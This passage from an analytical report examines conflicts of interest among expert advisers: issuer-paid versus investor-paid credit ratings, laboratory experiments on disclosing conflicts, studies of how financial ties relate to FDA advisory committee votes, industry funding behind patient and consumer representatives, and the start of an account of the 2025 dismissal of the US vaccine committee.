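Comparing ratings of the same bonds rules out many alternative explanations, since a change in the economy or in a borrower's finances should have affected both agencies' ratings. It cannot rule out a change inside S&P at about the same time. But S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it faced a greater conflict of interest, which Jiang and colleagues measured by higher expected fees or lower credit quality. A general relaxation of standards would probably have raised its ratings of other bonds too.

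Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, however, because S&P's earlier ratings might have been too low. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies charging issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default than those charging investors, and therefore reinterpreted the rise in ratings as a sign of better information. An agency might learn more from a company that is its client, or have more money to spend on analysis. The rise alone shows only that the method of payment probably affected the ratings. Showing that the switch made them worse would require evidence that the bonds with raised ratings defaulted more often than those ratings implied.

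Comparisons of more recent ratings do not consistently favour either payment method. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared an issuer-paid agency with an investor-paid one and found a wider gap between their ratings where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. But Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which charges investors, and found that neither arrangement produced stricter or more accurate ratings overall. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch, which also charges issuers, was less strict and no more accurate. Differences between firms may matter more than who pays, although a comparison of four agencies cannot separate the two well.

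Investors also have interests. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports an experiment in which participants who produced ratings for investors leaned towards the client's financial position. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. Having another interested party pay instead of the applicant can therefore replace one bias with another. Auditors in Gujarat were paid from a pool that did not depend on their findings, so the results for investor-paid ratings are not strong evidence against that kind of payment.

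### Disclosing a conflict that the adviser cannot avoid

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people, unlike the listener in the Crawford-Sobel model, generally do not discount biased advice as much as they should, even after the adviser discloses a conflict of interest. Disclosure could also make the advice more biased. Some advisers felt that warning the listener gave them moral permission to exaggerate, which psychologists call moral licensing. Advisers also had a strategic reason to exaggerate, since they could expect the listener to discount what they said.

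Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, replicated the harmful effect of disclosure before testing a way to avoid it. They recruited 97 pairs of people from Pittsburgh. One person in each pair, the adviser, saw a grid of 900 dots and learned that exactly 409 were filled in. The other saw only nine of the dots and had to estimate the number filled in, with the adviser's help. The estimator earned $5 for an estimate within 10 dots of the true number. The adviser earned $5 if the estimate was too high, and $10 if it was too high by at least 100.

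Advisers who had to reveal this payment scheme overstated the number by 92 dots on average, compared with 29 for those who did not. Disclosure made the estimators trust the advice less but did not tell them the right number, and their estimates still rose with the advice, from an average of 14 dots too high to 100 too high. As a result, advisers earned more with disclosure, $6.09 on average compared with $3.53.

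Social pressure may also lead people to follow advice they distrust. In six experiments reported in *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosure could increase the pressure to comply with advice that people trusted less, because they felt obliged to satisfy the adviser's interests. In *Insinuation Anxiety* (2018), the same researchers found that people also worried that rejecting the advice would look like an accusation of bias. Three of the four experiments in that paper used imagined medical situations, and the other was a field experiment with money at stake for both sides. A committee member who has to contradict a colleague face to face could feel the same discomfort.

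### Letting advisers turn the conflict down

In their next experiment, with 101 new pairs, Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose how they would be paid. Advisers could choose to earn $5 if the estimate was accurate, which removed the conflict, or $10 if the estimate was at least 100 dots too high. Without disclosure, 63% of advisers chose the conflicted payment. When advisers knew that the estimator would see their choice, 33% did.

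A third experiment used 248 university alumni as advisers and students as estimators, and added a group of advisers who could choose whether to disclose. Voluntary disclosure worked about as well as mandatory disclosure. Every adviser in that group who refused the conflict of interest chose to disclose that they had, and the estimators learned if an adviser had not disclosed.

| Experiment and condition | Advisers who accepted the conflict | Average overstatement in advice | Estimates within 10 dots |
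|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no choice, not disclosed | all | 29 dots | 27% |
| 1: no choice, disclosed | all | 92 dots | 13% |
| 2: choice, not disclosed | 63% | 62 dots | 14% |
| 2: choice, disclosed | 33% | 8 dots | 35% |
| 3: choice, not disclosed | 39% | 57 dots | 30% |
| 3: choice, disclosure required | 16% | 23 dots | 51% |
| 3: choice, disclosure voluntary | 24% | 32 dots | 52% |

Disclosure helped because it led fewer advisers to take the conflicted payment. It did not make those who still took it noticeably more honest. In the third experiment, advisers who accepted the conflict overstated the number of dots by about 140 whether or not they had to disclose it. In the second experiment, most of the advisers who turned the conflict down gave ethical reasons, and on average they earned less than those who accepted it.

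Sah and Loewenstein also cite evidence from outside the laboratory. After Washington, DC, required drug companies to disclose their marketing costs, their spending, including on gifts to doctors, fell between 2007 and 2010. Sah and Loewenstein acknowledge they cannot tell whether doctors refused the gifts or companies stopped offering them. A downward trend in one city is also weak evidence that disclosure caused the fall.

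### Applying the disclosure results to expert boards

Laboratory results on disclosure are inconsistent. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) explain the inconsistency by arguing that experiments with favourable results often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose, which makes the advice easy to discount. A cardiologist who consults for a drug company may sincerely believe an inflated estimate of the benefit of the company's drug, and colleagues who can see that sincerity may discount the estimate too little. But a sincere expert has no deliberate lie to enlarge after disclosure, so the dot experiment may also overstate how much experts on a board would exaggerate.

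Board members usually meet again, so they have reputations to protect, unlike the anonymous pairs in the dot experiments. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy studied advisers with reputations at stake, whose clients had to judge the value of jars of coins. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. The second conclusion is less reassuring for boards, because their members seldom compete to advise one another.

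Experts with conflicts of interest may also be right. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, Sah and Feiler (2020) objected that earlier studies had often confounded disclosure with poor advice, so they designed six experiments in which the advice was good. If a specialist with a conflict correctly warns a committee about a side effect, and disclosing the conflict leads colleagues to ignore the warning, their decision is worse.

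Boards have protections that the estimators lacked. An estimator who saw only nine of 900 dots had little choice but to rely on the adviser, whereas committee members can read the trial data and question other experts. An appointing authority can also exclude a member who discloses an interest, while the estimators could not exclude their adviser. The experiments are therefore a better guide to what happens when a conflicted member discloses an interest and stays than to a system that uses disclosure to decide who must leave. In a later review, *The paradox of disclosure*, Sah (2023) recommended involving an outside third party and stressed that the effect of disclosure depends heavily on how it changes the adviser's behaviour.

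Whether disclosure can lead people to avoid a conflict of interest depends on whether they can give up the interest. A scientist who expects to serve on a board can refuse a consulting contract or sell shares, and the prospect of disclosure may encourage that. But the scientist cannot undo twenty years of work on a treatment, and may not be able to change employer. A commercial certifier has even less choice while applicants pay its fees. Publishing those fees would leave the certifier in much the same position as advisers in an experiment who could not avoid their conflict, and whose advice got worse when it was disclosed.

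## Voting records of FDA drug committees

The FDA's drug committees vote in public. Their transcripts show how members voted and which financial ties they declared, with more detail about the ties since 2002. Researchers have compared these ties with thousands of votes and reached conflicting results. The records cover only the people the FDA allowed to vote, so interpreting them requires some knowledge of how the agency decides who may take part.

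### How the FDA clears a member

The FDA reviews committee members' finances before appointing them and again before each meeting, according to *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009), a study the agency commissioned from the consultancy Eastern Research Group. Staff tell members which products, companies and issues the meeting concerns, and each member fills in a confidential disclosure form, Form 3410. The form covers investments, jobs, consulting, research contracts and patents, and includes the financial interests of a spouse or dependent child. It also covers speaking, writing and expert-witness work from the previous 12 months, and any other relationship that could make the member look partial.

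FDA staff first compare the answers with section 208 of the federal criminal code, which generally bars government employees, including most committee members, from taking part in a matter that could affect their own finances or those of their spouse or children. Under guidance from 2008, staff asked whether the meeting concerned particular companies or an identifiable group of them, whether its outcome would directly and predictably affect any organisation's finances, and whether the member had a stake in that organisation. Regulations exempted some stakes as too remote or too small to matter.

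A member who failed this test needed a waiver to take part. Under the 2008 guidance, members generally could not get a waiver if their disqualifying interests, combined with those of their spouse and minor children, came to more than $50,000. Below that limit, staff asked whether the committee needed the member's expertise, whether that need outweighed the conflict, and whether another waiver would exceed the cap on waivers.

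Section 502 of the federal ethics regulations covers appearance issues. Staff consider whether a reasonable person might question the member's impartiality, for example because of involvement in a related lawsuit. An interest more than a year old can count. If the FDA finds an appearance issue but still wants the member to take part, it can authorise this if the government's interest in the member's participation outweighs the doubts about impartiality.

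Members with either problem can step aside, or the FDA can recuse them. If the FDA grants a waiver instead, it must publish the type and size of the interest, and its reasons for granting it, at least 15 days before the meeting. Outside experts whom the FDA invites to give presentations can speak despite a conflict without a formal waiver, as long as they acknowledge the interest at the meeting.

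GAO counted the results of this process at 17 meetings of the two committees that review opioids, held between June 2018 and May 2025. The FDA sent 496 invitations to members, about 29 per meeting. Fifteen invitations ended in recusal, and the agency issued seven authorisations and one waiver. When it granted the waiver, it noted that the member's shares in two competing firms made up less than 5% of their investments outside property.

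GAO considered these results comparable to those of the FDA's other drug committees, for which it had figures up to September 2024. The cancer committee stands out for both recusals and waivers.

| Committees | Invitations | Recusals | Waivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid-related | 496 | 15 (3.0%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| Oncologic Drugs | 673 | 57 (8.5%) | 24 (3.6%) |
| Other drug committees | 1,893 | 66 (3.5%) | 27 (1.4%) |

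A low recusal rate could mean that the FDA has few members with conflicts, avoids inviting them, or is lenient when it reviews their forms. The count includes only people the agency contacted about a meeting, so it misses experts whom staff ruled out earlier.

The FDA does not publish the criteria that would help outsiders tell these explanations apart. In 2012 Congress ordered it to issue guidance on how it reviews members' financial interests. The agency withdrew its 2008 guidance in 2019, intending to update it, but had not issued a replacement by March 2026. GAO recommended that the FDA post its current method in the meantime. The health department, which oversees the FDA, replied that the agency would post milestones and timelines for the new guidance, which would not disclose the criteria themselves.

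### Ties to the applicant and ties to its rivals

In 2005 an FDA committee considered the risks of three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had received consulting fees from at least one of the manufacturers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. If the members with conflicts had not voted, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market, according to *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006).

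One meeting may be exceptional, so Lurie and colleagues at the consumer group Public Citizen examined 221 earlier meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one member declared a conflict at 73% of them. For the 76 meetings with a usable yes-or-no vote on a specific product, the researchers compared the votes of members with and without conflicts at the same meeting. This kept differences in drug quality from distorting the comparison.

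Members with any declared tie were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug as members without one. If 60% of the members without a tie at a meeting supported a drug, about 66% of those with a tie would. This figure compares individual voters, and one extra vote rarely changes a committee's decision. Lurie and colleagues nevertheless described it as a 10% greater likelihood that the meeting would favour the drug.

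Members with ties to a rival company were 1.20 times as likely to vote for the drug, even though a rival would usually gain from its rejection. For members with ties to the applicant, the ratio was 0.74, but only 11 meetings had data for that comparison. The margin of error ran from 0.39 to 1.39, so the true ratio could have been well below or well above 1.

The FDA objected that Lurie and colleagues had treated every vote for a drug as a vote for the industry's interests, and argued that members had tended to vote against the companies they had ties to. Lurie and colleagues suggested that the FDA might have screened ties to applicants more strictly, leaving only weaker ones in the data, or that having any tie might indicate a generally favourable attitude to industry. The second explanation resembles the cultural capture that Kwak described.

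The FDA then paid for the ERG study, in which Ackerley and colleagues added later meetings and committees on devices and biological products to Public Citizen's data and analysed votes at 172 meetings between 2001 and early 2008. The ratio was again above 1 for ties to a rival (1.13) and below 1 for ties to the applicant (0.85), but both ratios were closer to 1 than before and neither differed clearly from it. The team also simulated the votes, assuming that conflicted members voted for the product with the same probability as their unconflicted colleagues at that meeting. The simulation predicted 82.5 favourable votes from members with ties to rivals, with a likely range of 72 to 93. The actual number was 95, so these members still seemed slightly more favourable than chance would explain.

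Both teams also recalculated the results without the votes of conflicted members. Lurie and colleagues found that this made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but never changed the result. The 31 meetings are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because removing conflicted members can shrink the margin even when they voted like everyone else. For example, a 12–0 vote for a drug becomes 9–0 without three conflicted members. When Ackerley and colleagues left out unanimous votes, removing members with ties to the applicant made the margin less favourable at 19 meetings and more favourable at 18.

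In the larger ERG sample, excluding all conflicted members would have changed the outcome at seven of 139 meetings. Four results would have become ties, two ties would have become decisions, and one vote would have reversed. The reversed vote was on FluMist, a nasal flu vaccine, which a committee had supported nine to six for young children without a history of wheezing. The calculation doesn't account for how replacements might have voted or how conflicted members might have influenced others during discussion. However, neither team found a clear relationship between the share of conflicted members at a meeting and the result. One might expect such a relationship if those members often persuaded their colleagues.

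The sponsors of these studies also had interests. The FDA was defending its own committees, and Public Citizen had threatened to sue the agency over disclosure. But Ackerley and colleagues could largely reproduce the earlier results before extending them, and the main dispute was over interpretation. A more serious weakness is that both teams counted every declared tie equally. In the ERG data, 83% of consulting ties were worth $10,000 or less, so averaging could hide any effect of larger contracts.

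### Exclusive ties to the applicant

Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, analyzed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members on 1,168 questions, from 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She separated members whose only tie was to the applicant from those who also had ties to its competitors.

Members with ties only to the applicant were more likely to vote in its favour than members with no ties. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of a favourable vote in the two groups, was 1.49. If 70% of members without ties would vote for a product, an odds ratio of 1.49 implies that about 78% of members tied only to the applicant would do so. The odds ratio was 4.97 for members who served on advisory boards solely for the applicant, which would imply about 92%.

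Members with ties to both the applicant and its competitors had an odds ratio of 1.16, which could be due to chance. Someone who works for several companies may depend less on any one of them, or may be in demand because of a reputation for independence. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that "not all ties are alike", and warned that excluding people based on a simple count of their financial ties would remove some good experts along with the bad.

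Her results support looking more closely at exclusive ties, but they don't show that working for several firms makes a member impartial. The estimates of 1.49 and 1.16 are fairly close, and the difference could be due to chance. The figure for advisory boards is much larger, but companies may choose board members who already favour their drugs.

### Studies that found no clear relationship

Appearance issues are harder to study because the FDA doesn't publish its authorisations. *Association of Appearance of Conflicts of Interest With Voting Behavior* (Xu, Emenanjo and colleagues, 2017) draws on internal records of 385 meetings across the agency from 2008 to 2014, during which the FDA issued 201 authorisations. It reports no association between appearance issues and votes. Peter Lurie, one of the researchers, had led the 2006 study before moving to the FDA. In testimony for the Center for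 Science in the Public Interest (CSPI, 2024), he called the result reassuring but acknowledged that the study was "not highly powered", meaning it could have missed a modest effect.

Khan, Elsolh and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration*, examined all 34 available meetings at which the gastrointestinal drugs committee voted on a product between 1998 and 2018. They found no significant relationship between ties and votes, but only 33 of the 476 votes came from members with ties to the applicant. With so few, chance alone could easily move the share of those votes in favour by 16 percentage points in either direction. The odds ratio for those members was 1.18, with a margin of error from 0.56 to 2.39. That range includes Pham-Kanter's 1.49, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

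In the economics paper *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019), Cooper and Golec found that the link between conflicts of interest and votes depends on which ties the researcher counts. (The University of Chicago's online repository credits the paper to Cooper and Riskind.) Conflicted members were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's own narrow measure of a conflict, but the relationship was significantly negative under a broader measure. They found stronger evidence that members' characteristics, such as expertise, affected their votes. An earlier version, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, reported little significant evidence that members voted in their financial interests, and that links to advocacy groups influenced votes.

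| Study | Data | Members with ties, compared with members without |
|---|---|---|
| Lurie and colleagues | 76 meetings, 2001–2004 | Ties to a rival: more favourable. Ties to the applicant: unclear |
| Ackerley and colleagues | 172 meetings, 2001–2008 | Ties to a rival: slightly more favourable by one method. Ties to the applicant: unclear |
| Pham-Kanter | 15,739 votes, 1997–2011 | Ties only to the applicant: more favourable. Ties to rivals as well: no clear difference |
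| Xu and colleagues | 385 meetings, 2008–2014 | Appearance issues: no association |
| Khan and colleagues | 476 votes, 1998–2018 | No clear difference |
| Cooper and Golec | Drug committees, 1997–2012 | Narrow measure: slightly more favourable. Broad measure: less favourable |

*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, 2026), a systematic review in *Value in Health*, covered 18 peer-reviewed studies published between 2006 and 2022. Across the studies, the share of meetings with a conflicted voting member ranged from 15% to over 70%. The evidence linking conflicts to members' votes was mixed, while the link between financial ties and opinions was much more consistent among the public speakers who address committees. Counting the studies for and against a link would be misleading because several analyse the same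 meetings.

### Why the results differ

The FDA tries to exclude the most serious conflicts before the vote, so the remaining ones look less harmful than conflicts in general. Suppose a drug would have the support of 60% of experts without ties, 62% of those with small ties and 90% of those with large ties. If a fifth of the conflicted experts had large ties, about 68% of all conflicted experts would support the drug. Once the FDA recused those with large ties, a researcher would see 62% support among the remaining conflicted members and 60% among members without ties, and might conclude that conflicts hardly matter. Voting records can therefore suggest that screening works, but they can't show that the FDA could safely stop screening.

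Conflicted members may also be better judges than their colleagues, which complicates comparisons of their votes. If most drugs that reach a committee deserve approval, a better judge will vote for approval more often without being biased. If a drug's flaws are hard to spot, a better judge could vote for approval less often. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) used a statistical model to estimate each member's skill separately from any bias connected with financial ties, which a simple comparison of votes cannot do.

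Researchers also have to decide what counts as an interest, and their choice may explain why some members appear to vote against their own finances. A shareholder in a rival company usually gains if a drug fails, but a consultant to that rival may want the FDA to accept the same kind of evidence for the next drug. Even ordinary shareholdings may give a member little reason to vote one way. Golec and Vernon (2009), in *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?*, found that committee meetings had weak or statistically insignificant effects on the share prices of the companies supposedly affected. Investors may have anticipated some of the votes, and share prices don't measure a member's chances of further consulting work. Still, a researcher who treats a few shares and a seat on a company's advisory board as equivalent is likely to underestimate the effect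 of the seat.

Bias is also hard to detect in many of the votes. At 34 of the 76 meetings in the 2006 study, every member voted the same way. When the evidence for a drug is overwhelming, even a strongly biased member will usually vote like everyone else. A conflict of interest is more likely to affect a close decision, such as the 9–6 vote on FluMist, but few of the recorded votes were close.

Together, the studies make a large, consistent bias among cleared members unlikely, but a modest bias would fit most of the data. Pham-Kanter's results suggest that ties to the applicant alone deserve stricter treatment than ties to several companies. None of the studies can show how the experts whom the FDA excluded would have voted.

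### What happened after the 2007 limits

Before 2007 the FDA could give waivers to members with fairly large investments. Lurie and colleagues noted that the agency automatically excluded anyone who had more than $100,000 in an affected company, or whose investments exceeded 15% of their net worth. The 2007 law capped waivers, and the cap tightened each year until 2012. The FDA's 2008 guidance set a general limit of $50,000, which was stricter than the law required.

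Conflicts became less common. On the gastrointestinal committee, Khan and colleagues found that members with ties cast about 32% of votes in 1996–2000 and 33% in 2001–2005, but only 8% in 2006–2010 and 7% in 2011–2015. They found no ties to applicants from 2006 onwards. Part of the fall in the share of votes may have come before the law, which was passed partway through 2006–2010. Pham-Kanter also reported fewer waivers across the FDA's drug committees and associated the decline since late 2008 with the law, as did Cooper and Golec.

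Waivers remained uncommon after Congress removed the cap in 2012. Between zero and almost 4% of meeting participants had one each year from 2015 to 2024, according to FDA figures cited by GAO. The cap therefore can't be the only reason waivers were rare. The FDA may have kept its stricter approach, or experts with large conflicts may have stopped accepting invitations.

Cooper and Golec found that expertise fell and votes for approval increased after the new rules, which may have caused the drop in expertise. The increase in votes fits their broader measure, under which members with ties were less likely to support approval. It fits less well with the ERG study, in which members with ties to rivals were somewhat more favourable. The effect of the law is also hard to separate from changes in the drugs under review when comparing votes over time. More votes for approval don't necessarily mean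 worse decisions. To show that decisions got worse, researchers would have to track how many of the drugs proved unsafe or ineffective.

Supporters of the cap worried more about bias than about lost expertise. In an analysis she led, Wood, a former FDA official, argued that committees dominated by experts with industry ties might be more likely to dismiss evidence of risks (Medical Xpress, 2013). She and her colleagues noted that many people saw removing the cap as a top priority for drug companies in 2012. Wood's concern is reasonable, but the voting studies provide only limited support for it.

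Whether stricter rules must reduce expertise depends on how many qualified people without conflicts the FDA can find. Lurie and colleagues found that in 2001–2004, declared conflicts ranged from 10% of attendances on the reproductive health committee to 51% on the anaesthetics committee. The rate was 20% or lower on seven of the 16 committees. Lurie and colleagues took this as evidence that the FDA could assemble committees largely free of conflicts if it tried hard enough. That may be true in many fields, but the differences could also reflect how much of the research in each specialty depends on companies. If so, some committees could easily meet a uniform limit, while others would lose many of their best-qualified members.

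### How often the FDA follows its committees

A biased vote does more harm if the FDA acts on it. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 409 drug committee meetings from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's later action matched the committee's recommendation in 262 of the 298 cases where the two could be compared, or 88%.

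This doesn't prove that the committees changed the FDA's decisions in those cases. Members may have predicted what staff already intended to do, since both groups saw much the same evidence. Daval and colleagues also suggest that the FDA may organise a committee in a way that favours the decision it wants. If so, studying members' financial ties would miss an important influence on the result, which is the agency's choice of members and questions.

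By November 2022, the FDA's actions had differed from 25 of 207 committee votes on new drugs, and in 20 of those cases the agency had approved a drug that the committee had voted against. It eventually approved 97% of the drugs that committees supported and 33% of those they opposed. The best-known recent disagreement was over the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which the FDA approved despite a nearly unanimous vote against it.

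The FDA's lean towards approval depends on how long drugs are followed after the vote. After one year, the FDA had approved 85% of the drugs with a favourable vote and had not approved 88% of those with an unfavourable one, so it was following both kinds of recommendation about equally often. When it approved a new drug after an unfavourable vote, it typically did so almost two years later, so many of the later approvals may have rested on evidence that the committee never saw. Daval and colleagues cite an earlier study of votes from 2008 to 2015, which followed each drug for only one year and found that the FDA was usually more restrictive than its committees when they disagreed.

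The FDA sometimes overrode the committee's advice more directly. Members voted to delay the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib until trial results were available, but the FDA approved both before it had those results. It waited for the trial before approving a new use of pembrolizumab, also a cancer drug, but didn't ask the committee to assess the findings. The agency rarely called a committee back after an unfavourable vote. In all eight cases where it held a second vote on a new drug, the committee supported the drug and the FDA approved it.

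Committees have also had fewer chances to influence decisions. The FDA held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 but only 18 in 2021. According to another study that Daval and colleagues cite, the share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. Conflict rules for committee members could not affect the approval of the other 94%, because the FDA approved those drugs without a committee vote.

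## Patient, consumer and industry seats on US health panels

The voting studies are mostly about scientists, but FDA drug committees also reserve seats for people who represent a group. By law, they include a consumer representative. Since 1991, the agency has also appointed patient representatives, who offer the perspective of people with the condition under discussion or their caregivers. Some committees also have an industry representative. The independence of the consumer and patient representatives depends on who funds them and who can remove them.

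### Drug-company money behind the public seats

Patient and consumer representatives seldom have direct financial ties to drug companies. More often, they have ties to an advocacy group that accepts company donations. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, measured how common these indirect ties were. They examined 234 meetings at which 12 FDA drug committees voted between 2013 and 2022. In total, 98 patient representatives and 39 consumer representatives took part.

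Kanter and Mankowitz took names and declared affiliations from meeting rosters and transcripts, then searched online for affiliations that nobody had mentioned at the meeting. They counted people as active in a group if they led it (such as founders or board members), held another post with leadership duties, or repeatedly took part in its work. Unpaid roles counted, but donating to a group or being briefly involved, such as through a training course or an annual event, did not. The researchers then searched each group's annual reports and website for drug companies that had donated in the year of the meeting, and checked whether any of these donors was the sponsor, the company whose product the committee was reviewing.

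At 38.0% of the meetings, at least one patient or consumer representative was active in a group with drug-company funding. At 25 meetings (10.7%), the sponsor itself had funded the group.

| Share of meetings with a representative whose group received money from | Patient representative | Consumer representative | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| any drug company | 25.8% | 17.4% | 38.0% |
| the product's sponsor | about 7% | about 5% | 10.7% |

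Among representatives with any affiliation, 51% of patient representatives and 74% of consumer representatives held senior roles in their groups, such as founder, director or board member.

The share of meetings that included a consumer representative with a tie to a company-funded group ranged from zero on five of the 12 committees to 89% on the nervous system committee. These extremes need careful reading because only 39 people filled the consumer seat at 224 meetings, so one long-serving appointee can account for most of a committee's total.

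The overall figures are probably too low. When Kanter and Mankowitz could not identify a group's donors in a given year, they assumed it had no drug-company donors. They could also have missed roles that left no trace online, and they did not count money from device or biotechnology firms. Their data end in 2022, but the rates had been stable or rising until then. However, the percentages do not distinguish a token donation from one that keeps a group running.

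Kanter and Mankowitz cite an earlier study that found conflicts of any kind in 19% of patient and consumer representatives' appearances from 2009 to 2012, with 9% involving a patient group's industry relationship. They think their own numbers are higher because they included more kinds of organisation and role, and searched more widely. The unit of counting also matters, because a meeting with two representatives has two chances to include a tie.

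The study did not test whether these ties affected votes or FDA decisions. Kanter and Mankowitz argue that they could, because at least 60% of committee votes are not unanimous. But a split vote can still have a wide margin. Influence through discussion is more plausible, because most of the scientists on the committee have never had the disease and may be reluctant to question a patient's account of living with it.

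### What the committee and the public learn

At meetings, representatives often did not disclose their links to sponsor-funded groups. Even when they named the group, the public had no official way to identify its donors.

The FDA may have known about and authorised some of the ties that Kanter and Mankowitz found, since its 2016 draft guidance treats active participation in an organisation with financial ties to the sponsor as an appearance issue. GAO reports that the FDA granted 123 such authorisations between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, including 87 to members of drug committees. The authorisations are confidential, so nobody outside the agency can match them to the ties.

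Members may also have overlooked the question. It comes under "Other Involvements", a section that takes up about 2% of the disclosure form, and the instructions give examples that suit scientists, such as gifts of research materials. Kanter and Mankowitz recommend rewriting the form, finishing the guidance and publishing the authorisations. The FDA could probably rewrite the form fairly easily, but publishing the authorisations would probably require a change to federal ethics regulations.

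### Speakers at public hearings

Members of the public can also speak at a committee's open hearing, but they cannot vote. The FDA encourages them to disclose financial interests but cannot screen them as it screens members. At the 17 opioid meetings that GAO examined, the public gave 137 presentations, of which 109 included a disclosure statement and 28 did not. Speakers reported no conflict in 74 of the statements and said in 20 that a drug company had paid for travel or lodging.

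A larger study covered 161 drug committee meetings from 2015 to 2023, at which 1,217 people gave 1,481 testimonies. Patients and family members gave 48% of them and clinicians 21%, according to Mass General Brigham's *Positive experiences, conflicts of interest dominate FDA drug advisory meetings*. HealthDay's *Most speakers at FDA advisory committee meetings support drug approval* reports that 82% of speakers supported approval, 11% opposed it and 7% were neutral. Forty-three percent disclosed a conflict of interest.

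Speakers with financial ties are even more likely to testify favourably. In the studies that Gentilini and colleagues reviewed, their odds of doing so were 3.0 to 6.1 times those of speakers without ties. If 70% of speakers without ties praised a drug, about 88% to 93% of speakers with ties would do so. Conflicts among members declined after the 2007 law, but the reviewers found no matching decline among speakers.

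Company money could produce this pattern without changing anyone's opinion. A company deciding whose flight to pay for has an incentive to choose patients who did well on its drug. Patients who did not benefit, or who stopped taking the drug because of side effects, may never hear about the meeting. The committee can then get a misleading picture of how patients fare, even if every speaker tells the truth.

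Disclosure does little about this, because the committee still does not learn what the absent patients would have said. If a fund that the company does not control paid travel costs, patients with bad experiences could at least attend. The speakers would still not be a representative sample, so members would still have to rely on trial data to judge how often a drug helps or harms.

Researchers have studied speakers at meetings more than the people who hold reserved seats. *Financial relationships between patient and consumer representatives and the health industry*, a systematic review, included only three studies of patient representatives, all of them about speakers at FDA meetings.

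### The case for patient groups with industry money

Excluding everyone whose group takes industry money would rule out much of the patient movement. Kanter and Mankowitz cite estimates that 68% of patient organisations, and 83% of the largest, receive donations from drug, device or biotechnology companies. A rare disease may have only one organisation that knows many of the patients, and few donors apart from companies developing treatments. A founder who has spent years talking to those patients can tell a committee which symptoms trouble them most and what risks they would accept.

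Patients also have their own reasons to want new drugs approved, so a patient group that lost its company funding might still testify for approval just as strongly. Donations also do not always make a group dependent on industry. Kanter and Mankowitz cite estimates that 12% of patient organisations received more than half of their funding from industry.

The FDA has heard a similar argument about scientists. A review it commissioned concluded that conflict-free committees would be expensive and slow to assemble, and perhaps unfeasible in some fields, according to The Tan Sheet's *Advisory Committees Free Of Conflicts May Be Unfeasible, FDA Review Says*.

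These are good reasons not to impose a blanket ban, but they justify some ties better than others. About 41% of the patient representatives in Kanter and Mankowitz's sample had no affiliation with an advocacy group, so the FDA can find patients without such ties. The argument from experience is also weak for consumer representatives, because they can give the general public's perspective without leading a group for a particular disease.

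Donations from the sponsor are the hardest to defend because they come from the company with the most to gain from the decision. They affected 25 meetings in ten years. Finding another representative for each of those meetings would have taken modest effort, except perhaps where the disease was very rare.

### Removing industry members and convening expert panels

In April 2025 the FDA commissioner announced that the agency would remove industry representatives from its advisory committees wherever the law allowed. GAO reports that he cited low public trust and the need to avoid potential conflicts of interest. But federal law requires certain committees, including those on new drugs and biological products, to include a representative of the drug manufacturing industry.

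Removing industry representatives from other committees may do little to reduce industry influence. Their colleagues know whom they speak for, but may not know that a consumer representative's group receives the sponsor's money, and the policy leaves that representative in place. It could also deprive a committee of practical knowledge about how companies run trials or make their products.

The FDA has started to seek advice outside its committees. In 2025 it convened five expert panels, which it describes as roundtable discussions among independent scientists who may recommend regulatory action. FDA officials told GAO that the Federal Advisory Committee Act does not cover these panels. If they are right, the panels do not have to follow the Act's rules on public access or its requirement for a fair balance of views.

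Worst Pills, Best Pills, a newsletter from the consumer group Public Citizen, objects that FDA leaders choose the panellists themselves and pay too little attention to conflicts of interest and range of expertise. It adds that the panels limit participation by the public and the FDA's own scientists, and that leaders can use them to advance a conclusion they have already reached. It cites the removal of prominent safety warnings from hormone treatments for menopause as an example.

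An agency may have good reasons to hold an informal discussion, particularly on a subject that no single committee covers. FDA leaders choose the members of formal committees too, but for those the agency generally publishes a request for nominations and must follow rules that outsiders can ask a court to enforce. GAO did not examine the expert panels, so its audit has no count of their members' conflicts to compare with the figures for drug committees.

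### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on how to use vaccines. Its recommendations help determine which vaccines most private health plans must cover without charge. On 9 June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, dismissed all 17 members. His department, Health and Human Services (HHS), said the aim was to restore public trust (HHS 2025).

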